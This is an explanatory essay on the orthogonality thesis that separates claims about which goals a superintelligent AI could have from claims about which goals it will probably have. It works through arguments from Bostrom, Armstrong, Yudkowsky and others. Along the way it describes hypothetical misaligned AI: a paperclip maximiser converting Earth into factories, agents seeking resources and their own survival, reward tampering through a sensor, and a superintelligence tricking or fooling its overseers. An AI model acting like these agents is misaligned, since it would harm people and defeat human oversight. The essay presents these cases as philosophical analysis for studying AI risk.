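# "More or less any final goal": whether the orthogonality thesis is about possible goals or likely ones

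## What the orthogonality thesis says and what it was written against

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately aims at. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any person and still aim at something pointless or cruel. People who worry about advanced AI often use the thesis as a premise, because if it is true, we cannot count on intelligence alone to make a machine safe. Philosophers dispute both the thesis and what follows from it.

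*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), contains the statement that later writers quote: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Bostrom then restates it as the claim that almost every degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal." The first version describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Every point on the graph stands for a possible agent, apart from some weak exceptions that Bostrom lists, such as a machine too simple to hold a complicated goal. The goal axis is only a metaphor, because goals have no natural order as numbers do.

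Bostrom defines "intelligence" as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps lead to a given result, regardless of whether the result is worth having. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because a man with that preference could still plan superbly.

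This is a thin notion of intelligence. Bostrom chose it because he wants to predict what a system would do, and a system can be very powerful even if a philosopher would not call it reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry he edited for the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, using the example of Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would capture all of a star's energy output. A machine that can build them is no less powerful if we decline to call it intelligent.

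Bostrom's paper glosses "final goals" only as "purposes", and John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, remarks that Bostrom never seems to define the phrase in his later book either. In the usual sense, a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to something else. If someone saves money to live near her grandchildren, the money is an instrumental goal and their company is perhaps a final one. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would often want the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

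### The view that intelligence brings goodness

Bostrom was writing against the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good because it was intelligent. He concludes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values that people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, benevolence and humility. (A superintelligence, in his usage, is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.)

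Thoughtful people have held this view, including Yudkowsky when he was younger. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that hosts his writings, he recalls thinking that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". He had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and nobody can explain a puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee, so the connection seemed obvious to him. The idea is also old. As Myers and Everett recall in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Socrates argued that virtue is a kind of knowledge, so that no one does wrong knowingly, and Kant based moral agency on rationality.

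In *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong names AI researchers who hold the view. András Kornai starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that any agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents or be inconsistent. Mark Waser holds that certain moralities act as attractors, so that any AI that began under mild constraints would drift towards them. Yudkowsky calls such positions "inevitablist". According to one of them, a machine built to make paperclips would think about that goal, see that it was stupid, and come to value all sapient life.

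Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, to test whether ordinary people also reason this way. In two pilot studies, with 694 participants between them, people rated an AI comparable to current models, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly raised either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read about the gain in intelligence then rated the AI as more moral, but also as more dangerous. In another pilot, the evidence of high intelligence was a breakthrough in vaccine research, which Myers and Everett flag as a possible confound. These studies are evidence of what people infer from descriptions of machines, not of whether those inferences are correct.

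Bostrom thinks the mistake comes from treating machines as odd sorts of people. He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction covers showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, because the artist had projected human attraction onto a creature with no reason to feel it. Bostrom argues that human minds form a small cluster in the space of all possible minds. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us because we compare them only with other humans. Armstrong adds that even among humans, intelligence does not determine character, since eminent scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, one of his examples of genuine evil. He treats these few anecdotes only as a hint.

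The best-known example of a clever machine with a worthless goal is older than the thesis. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined that well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, so that its only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It needs no malice to do this, because people and cities are in the way or useful as material. More intelligence makes the outcome worse because the machine can make better plans for producing paperclips. It would not choose to change its goal, because it would judge the change by its present goal, and a machine that stopped caring about paperclips would make fewer of them.

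One objection is that a superintelligence would also be good at ethics, and so would see that making paperclips is not worth the harm. Bostrom accepted the first part in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence could surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. Leonard Dung replies to the second part in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He argues that such a machine might write excellent ethics papers and know exactly what it ought to do but have no motive to do it, and that being able to reconsider its goal would not give it a reason to abandon it.

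### The resemblance to Hume

The thesis looks like a modern version of an argument David Hume made in the eighteenth century. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". Reason finds out facts and means, and passions set the ends. He added that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. The modern Humean theory of motivation is roughly the view that motivation always requires desire, and PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that two main camps dispute it. If Hume was right, a clever machine could not become good just by acquiring true moral beliefs, because the beliefs alone would not move it to act. Bostrom gives three ways his thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation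 its beliefs produce. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or its makeup might be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. Danaher expects a staunch believer in moral facts to reject the first reply, on the ground that true moral beliefs would override the desires. He finds the second harder to defeat. Bostrom's thesis is about what "could" be combined, so he needs only to describe machines that might exist, as each reply does.

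### Possible, probable and independent

Most of the confusion in arguments about the thesis comes from failing to distinguish possibility from probability. An event is possible if it could happen, and probable to the degree that one should expect it. Any ticket in a lottery could win, for example, but each is unlikely to.

A measure is a rule that assigns sizes to sets. Counting is the simplest one. If three goals on a list of ten are dangerous, counting gives the set of dangerous goals a size of 3. A measure that gives extra weight to goals with short descriptions could give the same set a different size.

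Probabilities add up to 1, so if a firm's training method gives its systems one harmless goal from a list of ten with probability 0.9, the other nine have a combined probability of 0.1, however many of them are dangerous.

For the next two ideas it helps to have a name for the goals people hope for. Call a final goal human-compatible if a very capable system could pursue it without disaster for people. Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another:

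P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose 40 of 100 AI systems are highly intelligent, and 30 of those 40 have human-compatible goals. If a system picked at random is highly intelligent, the probability that it has human-compatible goals is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

Two properties are independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose 30 of 40 highly intelligent systems have human-compatible goals, and so do 45 of 60 less intelligent ones. The share is 75% in both groups, so knowing how intelligent a system is does not help predict whether its goal is human-compatible. If only 15 of the 60 less intelligent systems had such goals, or 25%, intelligence and goals would be dependent, and high intelligence would be good evidence of a human-compatible goal. In both cases, ten highly intelligent systems have goals that are not human-compatible.

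"Orthogonal" and "independent" seem to mean the same thing, and writers on the thesis often use them interchangeably. Bostrom speaks of "the independence of intelligence and final goals" that the thesis implies, and Armstrong's abstract has a similar phrase, although his paper goes on to restrict the thesis to "possible states". Myers and Everett first write that the thesis does not claim statistical independence and is compatible with intelligence and moral alignment going together in practice. But a page later they write that knowing how intelligent an agent is "should provide no diagnostic information about that agent's goals". That is statistical independence, and it does not follow from the thesis, because if intelligence and moral alignment did go together in practice, knowing one would be evidence about the other.

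### From "could" to "probably"

Bostrom's phrase "could in principle be combined" is about what is possible, but a person deciding how much to fear advanced AI wants to know what is likely. Dung points out that if a superintelligence would very probably, though not necessarily, have good goals, the orthogonality thesis would still be true, but the arguments that AI threatens human survival would be much weaker. The philosopher Peter Railton has given a reason to take this possibility seriously. He suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, a system that became highly intelligent would tend to acquire moral abilities along the way. Dung replies that a system can have moral abilities without being motivated to act on them. This dispute is about what to expect of real systems, so a thesis about what is possible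 can't settle it.

The paperclip maximiser is a counterexample to the claim that every superintelligence must be good, not a forecast. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, paperclips make a good illustration partly because it is very unlikely that anyone would build a machine with that goal.

Risk arguments often contain a forecast. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) summarised one that he attributed to Yudkowsky's institute. On this argument, if someone builds an advanced AI without provable safeguards, it will probably gain ability very fast, and the resulting superhuman system will probably have a design drawn from "the vast majority of mind-architectures", which do not fit human values well enough for people to survive. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, which he did not accept.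 The argument moves from how many designs are bad to what somebody will probably build. But engineers do not choose designs at random, and Armstrong, who defends the thesis, says that actual teams will probably aim at "a narrow target in the space of goals".

In a related exchange on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan answered a numbered argument by Yudkowsky, which concluded that advanced AI is not automatically nice and "by default does things we regard as harmful". Caplan complained about a premise stated as a possibility because, taken literally, such scenarios are always possible. He wished Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame.

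The possibility claim still has uses. Yudkowsky's wiki entry draws two modest conclusions from it: people can build a nice AI, and if they fail, the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. Danaher is unsure whether the thesis is true but recommends proceeding as if it were, given what is at stake. Bostrom warns in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. He goes on to say that a machine that only calculates the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a further claim that needs its own support.

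A reader can test any argument that runs from the orthogonality thesis to danger by taking it in order:

1. Find out which claim the writer is making. It may be that some intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, that intelligence rules out only a small share of goals, or that intelligent machines will probably have terrible goals.
2. Check the possibility claim on its merits, including how much the exceptions take away from it.
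3. Look for the place where "could" turns into "probably", and ask what the writer added there, because a possibility claim does not fix a probability.
4. Test whatever was added. It may be a way of spreading probability over goals without knowing how anyone builds AI, an account of how developers actually train their systems, or measurements of whether more capable models have better or worse goals.

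## Telling a claim about possible goals from a claim about likely goals

In his best-known sentence on the thesis, Bostrom claims that an agent of almost any intelligence "could in principle" have "more or less any" final goal. "More or less any" is a quantifier, like "all" or "most", and indicates how many things the claim covers. "Could in principle" is a modal operator, which turns a claim about what is into a claim about what is possible. Neither phrase indicates how likely any combination is.

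Suppose a theatre offers 490 of its 500 seats on its website. The manager can truthfully say that you can book more or less any seat online, even if everyone who uses the website ends up in row C. But "more or less any" is only right if the ten missing seats are a small part of the theatre, and that depends on how we measure it. They are 2% of the seats, but if they are boxes at £300 and every other seat costs £20, they bring in about 23% of the takings from a full house, and an investor might object to "more or less". Bostrom's sentence can likewise be about how large the range of possible goals is without being about which goals are likely.

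### Three readings

For an agent a, let I(a) be its level of intelligence and F(a) its final goal. Let G be the set of all final goals and E a list of exceptions that the writer states in advance.

On the possibility reading, the thesis is a claim about each goal in turn:

for every level i, and every goal g in G but not in E, there is a possible agent a with I(a) = i and F(a) = g

The list E has to come first, or the claim becomes empty. One reader made this complaint in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Yudkowsky's entry about the thesis on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. One of the comment's test cases is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders of the thesis had told the commenter that such preferences don't count as goals. But if "goals" just means whatever goals a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true by definition.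 Yudkowsky answered that the arguments he knew of still work if we set circular preferences aside, which amounts to adding them to E.

The thesis is that for every goal there is some possible agent that pursues it, perhaps a different kind of agent for each goal, and not that a single design would accept any goal. Yudkowsky makes this point with AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to a goal like creating huge diamonds. AIXI-tl is not a counterexample, because the thesis is only that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal in the whole space of designs.

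The coverage reading is about how much the exceptions take away. Let X be the set of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have, and let m be a measure on goals. Then, for some small number s:

m(X) / m(G) ≤ s

Anyone who makes this claim has to specify m and s. A short list of exceptions doesn't guarantee that X is small, because a single entry, such as "goals about the agent's own intelligence", can rule out infinitely many goals. Counting doesn't help either if there are infinitely many goals, because the fraction is then undefined.

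The probability reading is about systems that somebody builds, so the letter a now stands for one of those and not for any agent that might exist. Let K be a kind of goal, such as the human-compatible ones:

P(F(a) in K given I(a) ≥ i) = p

People rarely give p as a number. For example, "Advanced AI will almost certainly not share our goals" is a claim that p is close to 0 when K is the set of goals we share.

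Independence is a related claim, also about probability:

P(F(a) in K given I(a) = i) = P(F(a) in K), for every K and every i

This formula doesn't specify the probability, and if it were 75% for human-compatible goals, most highly intelligent systems would be safe in this respect. So an argument from independence to disaster needs a further premise implying that the probability of a good goal is low to begin with.

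### How to tell which reading a writer needs

The verb is the first clue. "Can exist" and "could be combined" are signs of a possibility claim, while "is independent of" and "will have" are signs of a probability claim. "Can freely vary" is harder to classify, since it might mean that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible or that the two are uncorrelated in practice.

When the verb leaves doubt, a reader can ask what observation would make the writer retract the sentence. If people built a thousand superintelligent machines by many different methods and all of them turned out to be kind, a writer who had claimed that such machines would probably be cruel would be badly wrong. A writer who had claimed only that a cruel superintelligence is possible would have nothing to retract, because the result wouldn't show that such a machine couldn't exist.

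| Reading | Typical wording | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | "can exist", "could in principle" | A proof that some goal not on the list of exceptions cannot go with some level of intelligence |
| Coverage | "few limits", "little constraint" | A demonstration that the impossible goals take up a large share, by the stated measure |
| Probability | "will probably have", "almost certainly" | Enough real systems whose goals differ from the forecast |
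| Independence | "unrelated to", "no information about" | A difference in goals between more and less intelligent systems |

The last thing to check is what the writer infers. If someone writes that a superintelligence "could have any goal" and concludes that we shouldn't count on it to be good, the possibility reading is enough, provided that "count on" means "treat as guaranteed". If the same person concludes that the machine will probably destroy us, the argument needs the probability reading, whatever verb the premise uses. A writer may also word the premise too strongly but draw a conclusion that needs only the possibility reading, so a careless verb alone doesn't show that the argument is fallacious.

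### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom describes a graph with a point for every "logically possible artificial agent", apart from his exceptions. Logical possibility is the weakest kind of possibility. It requires only that a thing's description contain no contradiction, so a machine can be logically possible even if nobody could ever build it.

Bostrom writes in his fourth footnote that the thesis implies "most any combination" of goal and intelligence level is logically possible. He then denies that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even if we knew how to build the intelligent part. An optimist therefore can't cite the thesis to show that engineers could install good goals at will. And if the thesis doesn't cover how hard it is to install any given goal, a pessimist can't use it to predict which goals engineers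 will end up installing.

Orthogonal axes meet at right angles however the points on the graph fall, so Bostrom's phrase "orthogonal axes" leaves open whether intelligence and goals are correlated. The phrase may suggest a stronger claim to some readers, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" for variables with no correlation. If we plot the heights of a thousand adults against their weights, the axes are orthogonal but the points still slope upwards, since taller people tend to be heavier. A tall person can be light and a short one heavy, but height is still a useful guide to weight.

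Bostrom's phrase "independence of intelligence and final goals" is harder to read as a claim about possible goals, because on its own it is worded like a claim about probability. But the sentence it appears in says that we may still be able to predict how a superintelligence would behave, and he goes on to give three ways of doing so. If we know who will build the machine and they are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they want it to have. If engineers copy a human brain into a computer, the copy may inherit that person's motives. And whatever its final goal, a machine is likely to pursue certain things that are useful for achieving it.

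Strictly, these suggestions are compatible with statistical independence, since the builder's wishes might be an excellent guide to a machine's goals while knowing its level of intelligence added nothing. But the suggestions do show that Bostrom did not think of a machine's goal as drawn at random from all possible goals. His definition is a claim about what is possible, and "independence" is a loose way of referring back to it.

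The wording became a little looser later. Jessica Taylor, who thinks the thesis is a bad metaphor, quotes the version in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which begins "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal" and continues with the familiar clause about what could in principle be combined. This version drops the 2012 phrase about axes "along which possible agents can freely vary", including the word "possible". Somebody who remembers only the first half of the new sentence has no modal verb to show that the claim is about possibility. Taylor finds the statement ambiguous even with the second half.

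### Armstrong's wording

Armstrong's definitions are more careful than the passages around them. After his opening examples of famous scientists, he explains "orthogonal" as "varying independently of each other, to some extent". He then asks whether high intelligence in machines would "go along with" certain goals. That is a question about correlation, and the right way to answer it would be to survey intelligent beings.

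When Armstrong states the thesis he will defend, he considers only which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist. He does not try to show that the two can vary freely "in any dynamical sense", and adds that such a sense might be hard to define. A dynamical claim would be about change over time, such as whether a machine's goal stays the same as the machine is made steadily more intelligent. He also leaves out lower levels of intelligence, since anyone can make an agent stupider. His thesis is then: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". The exceptions are goals too complex to be feasible and goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence.

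Saying that an agent "can exist" is a claim about possibility. Armstrong distinguishes two versions of this claim. One says the agent can exist in theory, and the stronger one says people could build it if they could build an AI at all. He says his arguments make the stronger version more likely but don't prove it. For agents people could build, he makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have".

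Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" is about which goals a highly intelligent machine "could" have, though it can sound like a claim that such a machine is about as likely to have one goal as another. The positions he opposes make his meaning clearer. "Incompleteness" is the view that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence of our design could have. "Convergence" is the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of present human motivations. He writes that incompleteness would be enough to contradict his thesis. A large block of unreachable goals would therefore refute "extremely little constraint", which makes it a claim about coverage. Armstrong doesn't give a measure, so "large" and "little" remain matters of judgement.

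This leaves out an important practical case. Suppose that ninety-five of every hundred superintelligences people build are benevolent, and the other five have strange goals that show how wide the range of possible goals is. Convergence is false, since not all of them have goals from the small set. Incompleteness may be false too. Armstrong's thesis survives, yet learning that a machine was superintelligent would be strong evidence that it was benevolent. Refuting the claim that all superintelligences must agree therefore doesn't refute the claim that most of them would.

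Armstrong's conclusion could mislead on this point. He writes that we "cannot rely on" an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent. This follows from his argument if relying on something means treating it as certain. But we ordinarily say we rely on trains and on the honesty of colleagues, knowing that both sometimes fail. To show that we couldn't rely on a superintelligence to be moral in this ordinary sense, he would need to show that it had an appreciable chance of being immoral.

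### Why Yudkowsky's strong form is not about frequency

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Both are claims about which agents could exist, though the name "strong" might lead a reader to think that the strong form claims machines with strange goals are common.

The weak form is that if a goal is tractable, meaning that it is feasible to compute how to achieve it, then "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that goal". The strong form adds that the agent needn't be "twisted or complicated or inefficient". Yudkowsky explains it by imagining that aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would remember to eat and to do any research that helped. On the strong form, a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at getting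 them as we would be if the aliens paid us. Its only difficulty, like ours, is finding out which actions lead to more paperclips.

The strong form of the thesis would be false if a machine could only go on wanting paperclips by having a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and if that blind spot also made it a worse thinker. An agent that made paperclips for pay could then outwit one that wanted them for their own sake. The dispute is over whether the goal itself handicaps an agent that has it. How many such agents anyone will build is a separate question, and Yudkowsky himself writes that the thesis "says nothing about whether a human AI researcher on Earth would want to build" a paperclip maker. Even if all goals were about equally easy to give a machine, nearly all the machines built could still have goals that somebody wanted them to have.

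Several kinds of number are easy to confuse in the discussion below the entry. Yudkowsky had put his confidence in the thesis at 99%, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought far too high. To check what they disagreed about, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal in technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the machine's efficiency must approach that of the best possible agent as both become more sophisticated. The 99% is Yudkowsky's confidence in a claim about what is possible, while the 95% is a measure of how well one possible machine would perform. Neither is the chance that a real machine will want paperclips, and someone could accept both figures and put that chance at one in a billion.

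Efficiency can still affect what comes to exist, given an account of how. Christiano sketched one. In it, two projects race to control the future, and the more productive one wins everything. Each project's productivity is random, with a typical spread of a factor of two in either direction, but one project's goal makes it 5% less productive. This penalty lowers the natural logarithm of its productivity by about 0.05. The logarithm of each project's productivity has a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.69, so for two independent projects the standard deviation of the difference is 0.69 × √2, or about 0.98. The penalty is only about a twentieth of that, so the less efficient project still wins about 48% of the time. Christiano remarks that the disadvantage grows if the race goes on long enough for luck to average out. The strong form fixes the size of the penalty, ideally at zero, but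 the 48% figure also depends on extra premises about the race, the spread and the winner taking everything.

Yudkowsky also discusses a still weaker version, which he calls "ultraweak", when he asks whether the arguments for the thesis would equally show that some minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. A sceptic might accept that such minds exist because there are so many possible minds, but still suspect that they would be feeble, or "unlikely to occur in the actual real world". The entry therefore distinguishes the existence of such minds from their likelihood.

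It comes closest to a forecast in a list of refinements about what human developers could do. One of these, "implementation dependence", is that the methods open to people are varied enough to produce both AI systems that share our values and ones that don't. This is a possibility claim, but it is more useful than Bostrom's because it concerns methods we could actually use. The opposing view, "pragmatic inevitability", is that almost all humanly feasible methods would lead to the same goal. This is again a claim about coverage, but of methods rather than goals. It is still not a probability, because developers might all choose one of the few methods that lead elsewhere.

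### The charge of equivocation

In 2022 a critic within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and often gives AI risk a high priority, accused others in the movement of shifting between three claims. The first is that almost any motivation could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly. The second is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, so caution is wise. The third and most ambitious is that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, so a machine with goals we could live with is extremely unlikely.

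The critic compared this to a motte and bailey, a medieval castle with a strong tower on a mound (the motte) beside a pleasant but poorly defended courtyard (the bailey). People live in the courtyard and retreat to the tower when attacked. In the critic's view, writers make the alarming claim in ordinary conversation, but when a sceptic challenges them, they defend only the claim that such goals are possible.

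In the terms used here, the tower is the possibility reading, and the cautious middle position is a probability claim with a moderate value. The most ambitious claim combines two claims, independence and a very low starting probability for human-compatible goals, and a person could accept either without the other. The critic also noticed that the tower is ambiguous. "Nothing rules this combination out" may mean that no one knows of a law connecting intelligence to motivation, or that no such law exists. The first claim is close to trivial. The possibility reading requires the second, and someone might yet discover such a law.

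To find out how people understood the thesis, the critic ran two informal polls. The first asked what the thesis implies about intelligence and final goals, and 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that there is no relationship between them or only an extremely weak one. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options describing theoretical possibility. Each poll had a flaw that may explain its result. In the first, as one person pointed out, respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither logically implies the other. In the second, an early comment called the absence of a statistical relationship "clearly false", which may have steered later voters away from that answer.

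The two polls had few respondents and majorities on opposite sides, so they mainly show that people's answers depend on how the question is worded. The critic guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to be about independence. The evidence justifies a range that wide, and it would be a mistake to quote either poll alone as a measure of how common the confusion is.

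The critic's published examples are easier to assess. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares the value of preparing to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear winter with the value of work on AI safety. Its introduction explains why AI might be dangerous. A machine that can do every human task could also program better machines, and so might improve very fast. The introduction then says that the goals of such an intelligence "are essentially arbitrary", citing Bostrom's 2012 paper, and that the machine could pursue them with great power.

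Armstrong uses the same two words in his abstract, where he says that superintelligent agents with "essentially arbitrary goals can exist". He claims only that such agents are possible, whereas Denkenberger and colleagues describe what the goals of the coming machine are. "Arbitrary" adds to the problem because it can mean "any you like" or "picked without reason", and the second meaning suggests that goals are chosen at random. Bostrom's paper does not support their sentence if "arbitrary" is read in the second sense. But they infer from the paper only "a potentially serious risk", which is a much milder claim, and the possibility of bad goals, together with great power, is arguably enough to support it. The critic is right about their wording but has a weaker case against their conclusion.

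The other example comes from *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. The critic quotes him on a single AI agent that designs better and better versions of itself: "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." This is a probability claim, and a run of machines with humanity's aims would refute it. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, also quotes the passage, with cuts, and shows that MacAskill is describing the scenario "most closely associated with" Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His "almost certainly" therefore applies to the agent in that scenario and not to advanced AI in general. The sentence does not mention orthogonality. It is also weaker than it sounds, because a machine whose aims were not humanity's might be harmless, such as one that cared only about proving theorems and did not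 seek more computers than it already had.

The critic's remaining case is a comment by the video-maker Robert Miles about why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space. That is a question about how to spread probability over goals.

Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky all define the thesis as a claim about what is possible, using the phrases "could in principle", "can exist" and "there exists at least one". They did so because they were answering people who think that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be good, and one possible exception is enough to refute that. When Armstrong posted a draft of his paper online, he wrote that it was aimed mainly at philosophers, and that it would succeed if it forced people who expect a smart AI to find the right morality to offer "positive arguments" instead of assuming that it will. Shifting the burden of proof in this way did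 not require him to show that a bad outcome was likely.

Yudkowsky's response to Caplan supports the same defence. His numbered argument there opens with the orthogonality thesis, and immediately after it he says there are "further reasons" why the problem might be difficult to solve. The thesis was never meant to justify a pessimistic forecast by itself, so whether his pessimism was justified depends on those reasons.

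## Checking the possibility claim and the size of its exceptions

Armstrong defends the thesis but writes that it is false if "taken literally", because some goals are incompatible with high intelligence. To check the possibility claim, we therefore need reasons to think that an intelligent agent could have almost any other goal, and an idea of how much of the range of possible goals the exceptions rule out.

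### Designs that accept any goal

The simplest argument comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent forecasts what each action would lead to and takes the action with the highest average utility. Suppose one action has a 60% chance of producing ten paperclips and otherwise produces none, while another produces four for certain. An agent that values each paperclip at 1 expects 6 from the first action and 4 from the second, so it takes the first. Changing the value of a paperclip to −1 reverses the agent's goal but leaves its ability to forecast unchanged. It now expects −6 from the first action and −4 from the second, so it takes the second.

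Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true of machines built this way, because the programmer can put any function in the slot. But he points out that humans, neural networks and programs produced by simulated evolution have no such slot, and the argument does not prove that a machine with one could be highly intelligent.

AIXI, an idealised agent described by Marcus Hutter, offers some evidence for the possibility claim. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to simpler programs, and chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward. Armstrong reports that no other reward maximiser can beat it by more than a fixed constant, and that we can tie a reward to any goal whose success we can measure. But AIXI is limited as evidence because no computer could run it and because, like AIXI-tl, it pursues only its reward signal. If it could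 get its reward by tampering with the sensor that counts paperclips, it would have no reason to make paperclips.

To get from ideal agents to real ones, Armstrong imagines giving a super-agent like AIXI the job of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and pursue some goal G. If the super-agent could succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not. However, the super-agent would fail if some unknown law prevented any efficient physical machine from having G. The thought experiment does not rule out such a law, but it does raise the question of what that law could be.

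Yudkowsky uses more recent designs to make a similar point. By early 2017 researchers had specified agents that could reason about themselves, keep their goals while rewriting their own code, and be given any utility function. Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. At n = 10 that is already about 10³⁰⁸ steps, so nobody could use these agents. But if every advanced AI must come to value all sapient life, it would have to be possible to make such a design efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips. Yudkowsky sees no hint of this in the work so far.

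### Borrowing somebody else's intelligence

Armstrong's oracle argument does not need a machine with a utility function. His oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a given decision. Suppose we connect one to an AI that has goal G and only human-level ability. The AI asks the oracle about the consequences of each option it can think of, then picks the one that serves G best. Armstrong concludes that the combination is a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies that such an agent could exist must also deny that anyone could build an oracle.

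This argument is a little too quick. If the AI thinks up a hundred plans of human quality, the oracle's forecasts let it choose the best of them, but a superintelligent planner might have thought of a better one. The AI would do better to ask the oracle which of all possible plans would lead to the most paperclips. An oracle that can answer this question is planning as well as forecasting.

Hume noticed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, and that the second kind needs some new premise. Yudkowsky points out that "Which plan would lead to the most paperclips?" is a question about what is the case, so an oracle might answer it without caring about paperclips. A machine that answers such questions and acts on the answers doesn't need an opinion on whether paperclips are worth making. Because it isn't doing moral reasoning,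 it isn't making a moral mistake that better reasoning would correct.

Armstrong also lists what would follow if some goal G were incompatible with high intelligence. No training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with G. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail even with a million years and huge resources. Nor could a rich and highly motivated society achieve G itself, since Armstrong counts a society as a kind of agent. He thinks this last consequence contradicts everything we know about human nature. It would be a strange result for a goal like making paperclips, since a country that wanted a great many paperclips could get them.

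The list is less powerful against someone who claims only that some such goal exists, since they need just one example from an enormous range, and it may be nothing like paperclips. A society might also pursue G only because it was paid to, in which case G would be a means and not a final goal. Armstrong deals with this second problem by imagining a person with a gun to their head, who will carry out the gunman's wishes in minute detail and is no less clever for being threatened. If we put the threatened agent and the gunman into one program, the whole program pursues the gunman's goal. The gunman's part needs little intelligence, because it only has to measure progress and punish failure. This argument works for machines of about human ability, but a superintelligent agent might trick the gunman. Armstrong accepts that his similar argument about a committee of overseers fails for an AI clever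 enough to fool anyone.

The same methods support his case against Convergence, the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. People who build an AI have purposes of their own, which they would be less likely to achieve if the AI's goals changed as it became more intelligent, so they would try to prevent this if they suspected it would happen. Convergence requires that they always fail, for nearly every goal, even when they know exactly what they are trying to prevent. Armstrong adds that if AI systems tend not to get the goals their designers intended, we could as easily expect accidents to give them a wider range of goals as expect them all to end up with the same few.

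He admits that this works less well against Incompleteness, the view that human designers can't give an AI large categories of goals. His arguments don't rule out that some kinds of goal are possible in theory but impossible for us to install.

### What the number of possible minds can prove

Yudkowsky's entry also contains an argument that doesn't depend on any design. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. A claim that some mind has a property P then has that many chances to be true.

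The size of the space of possible minds gives us some reason not to ask what "an AI" would want, as if all AIs were alike. But the same argument applies to any property a mind could have, including a belief that 2 + 2 = 5, so Yudkowsky says it supports at most the "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

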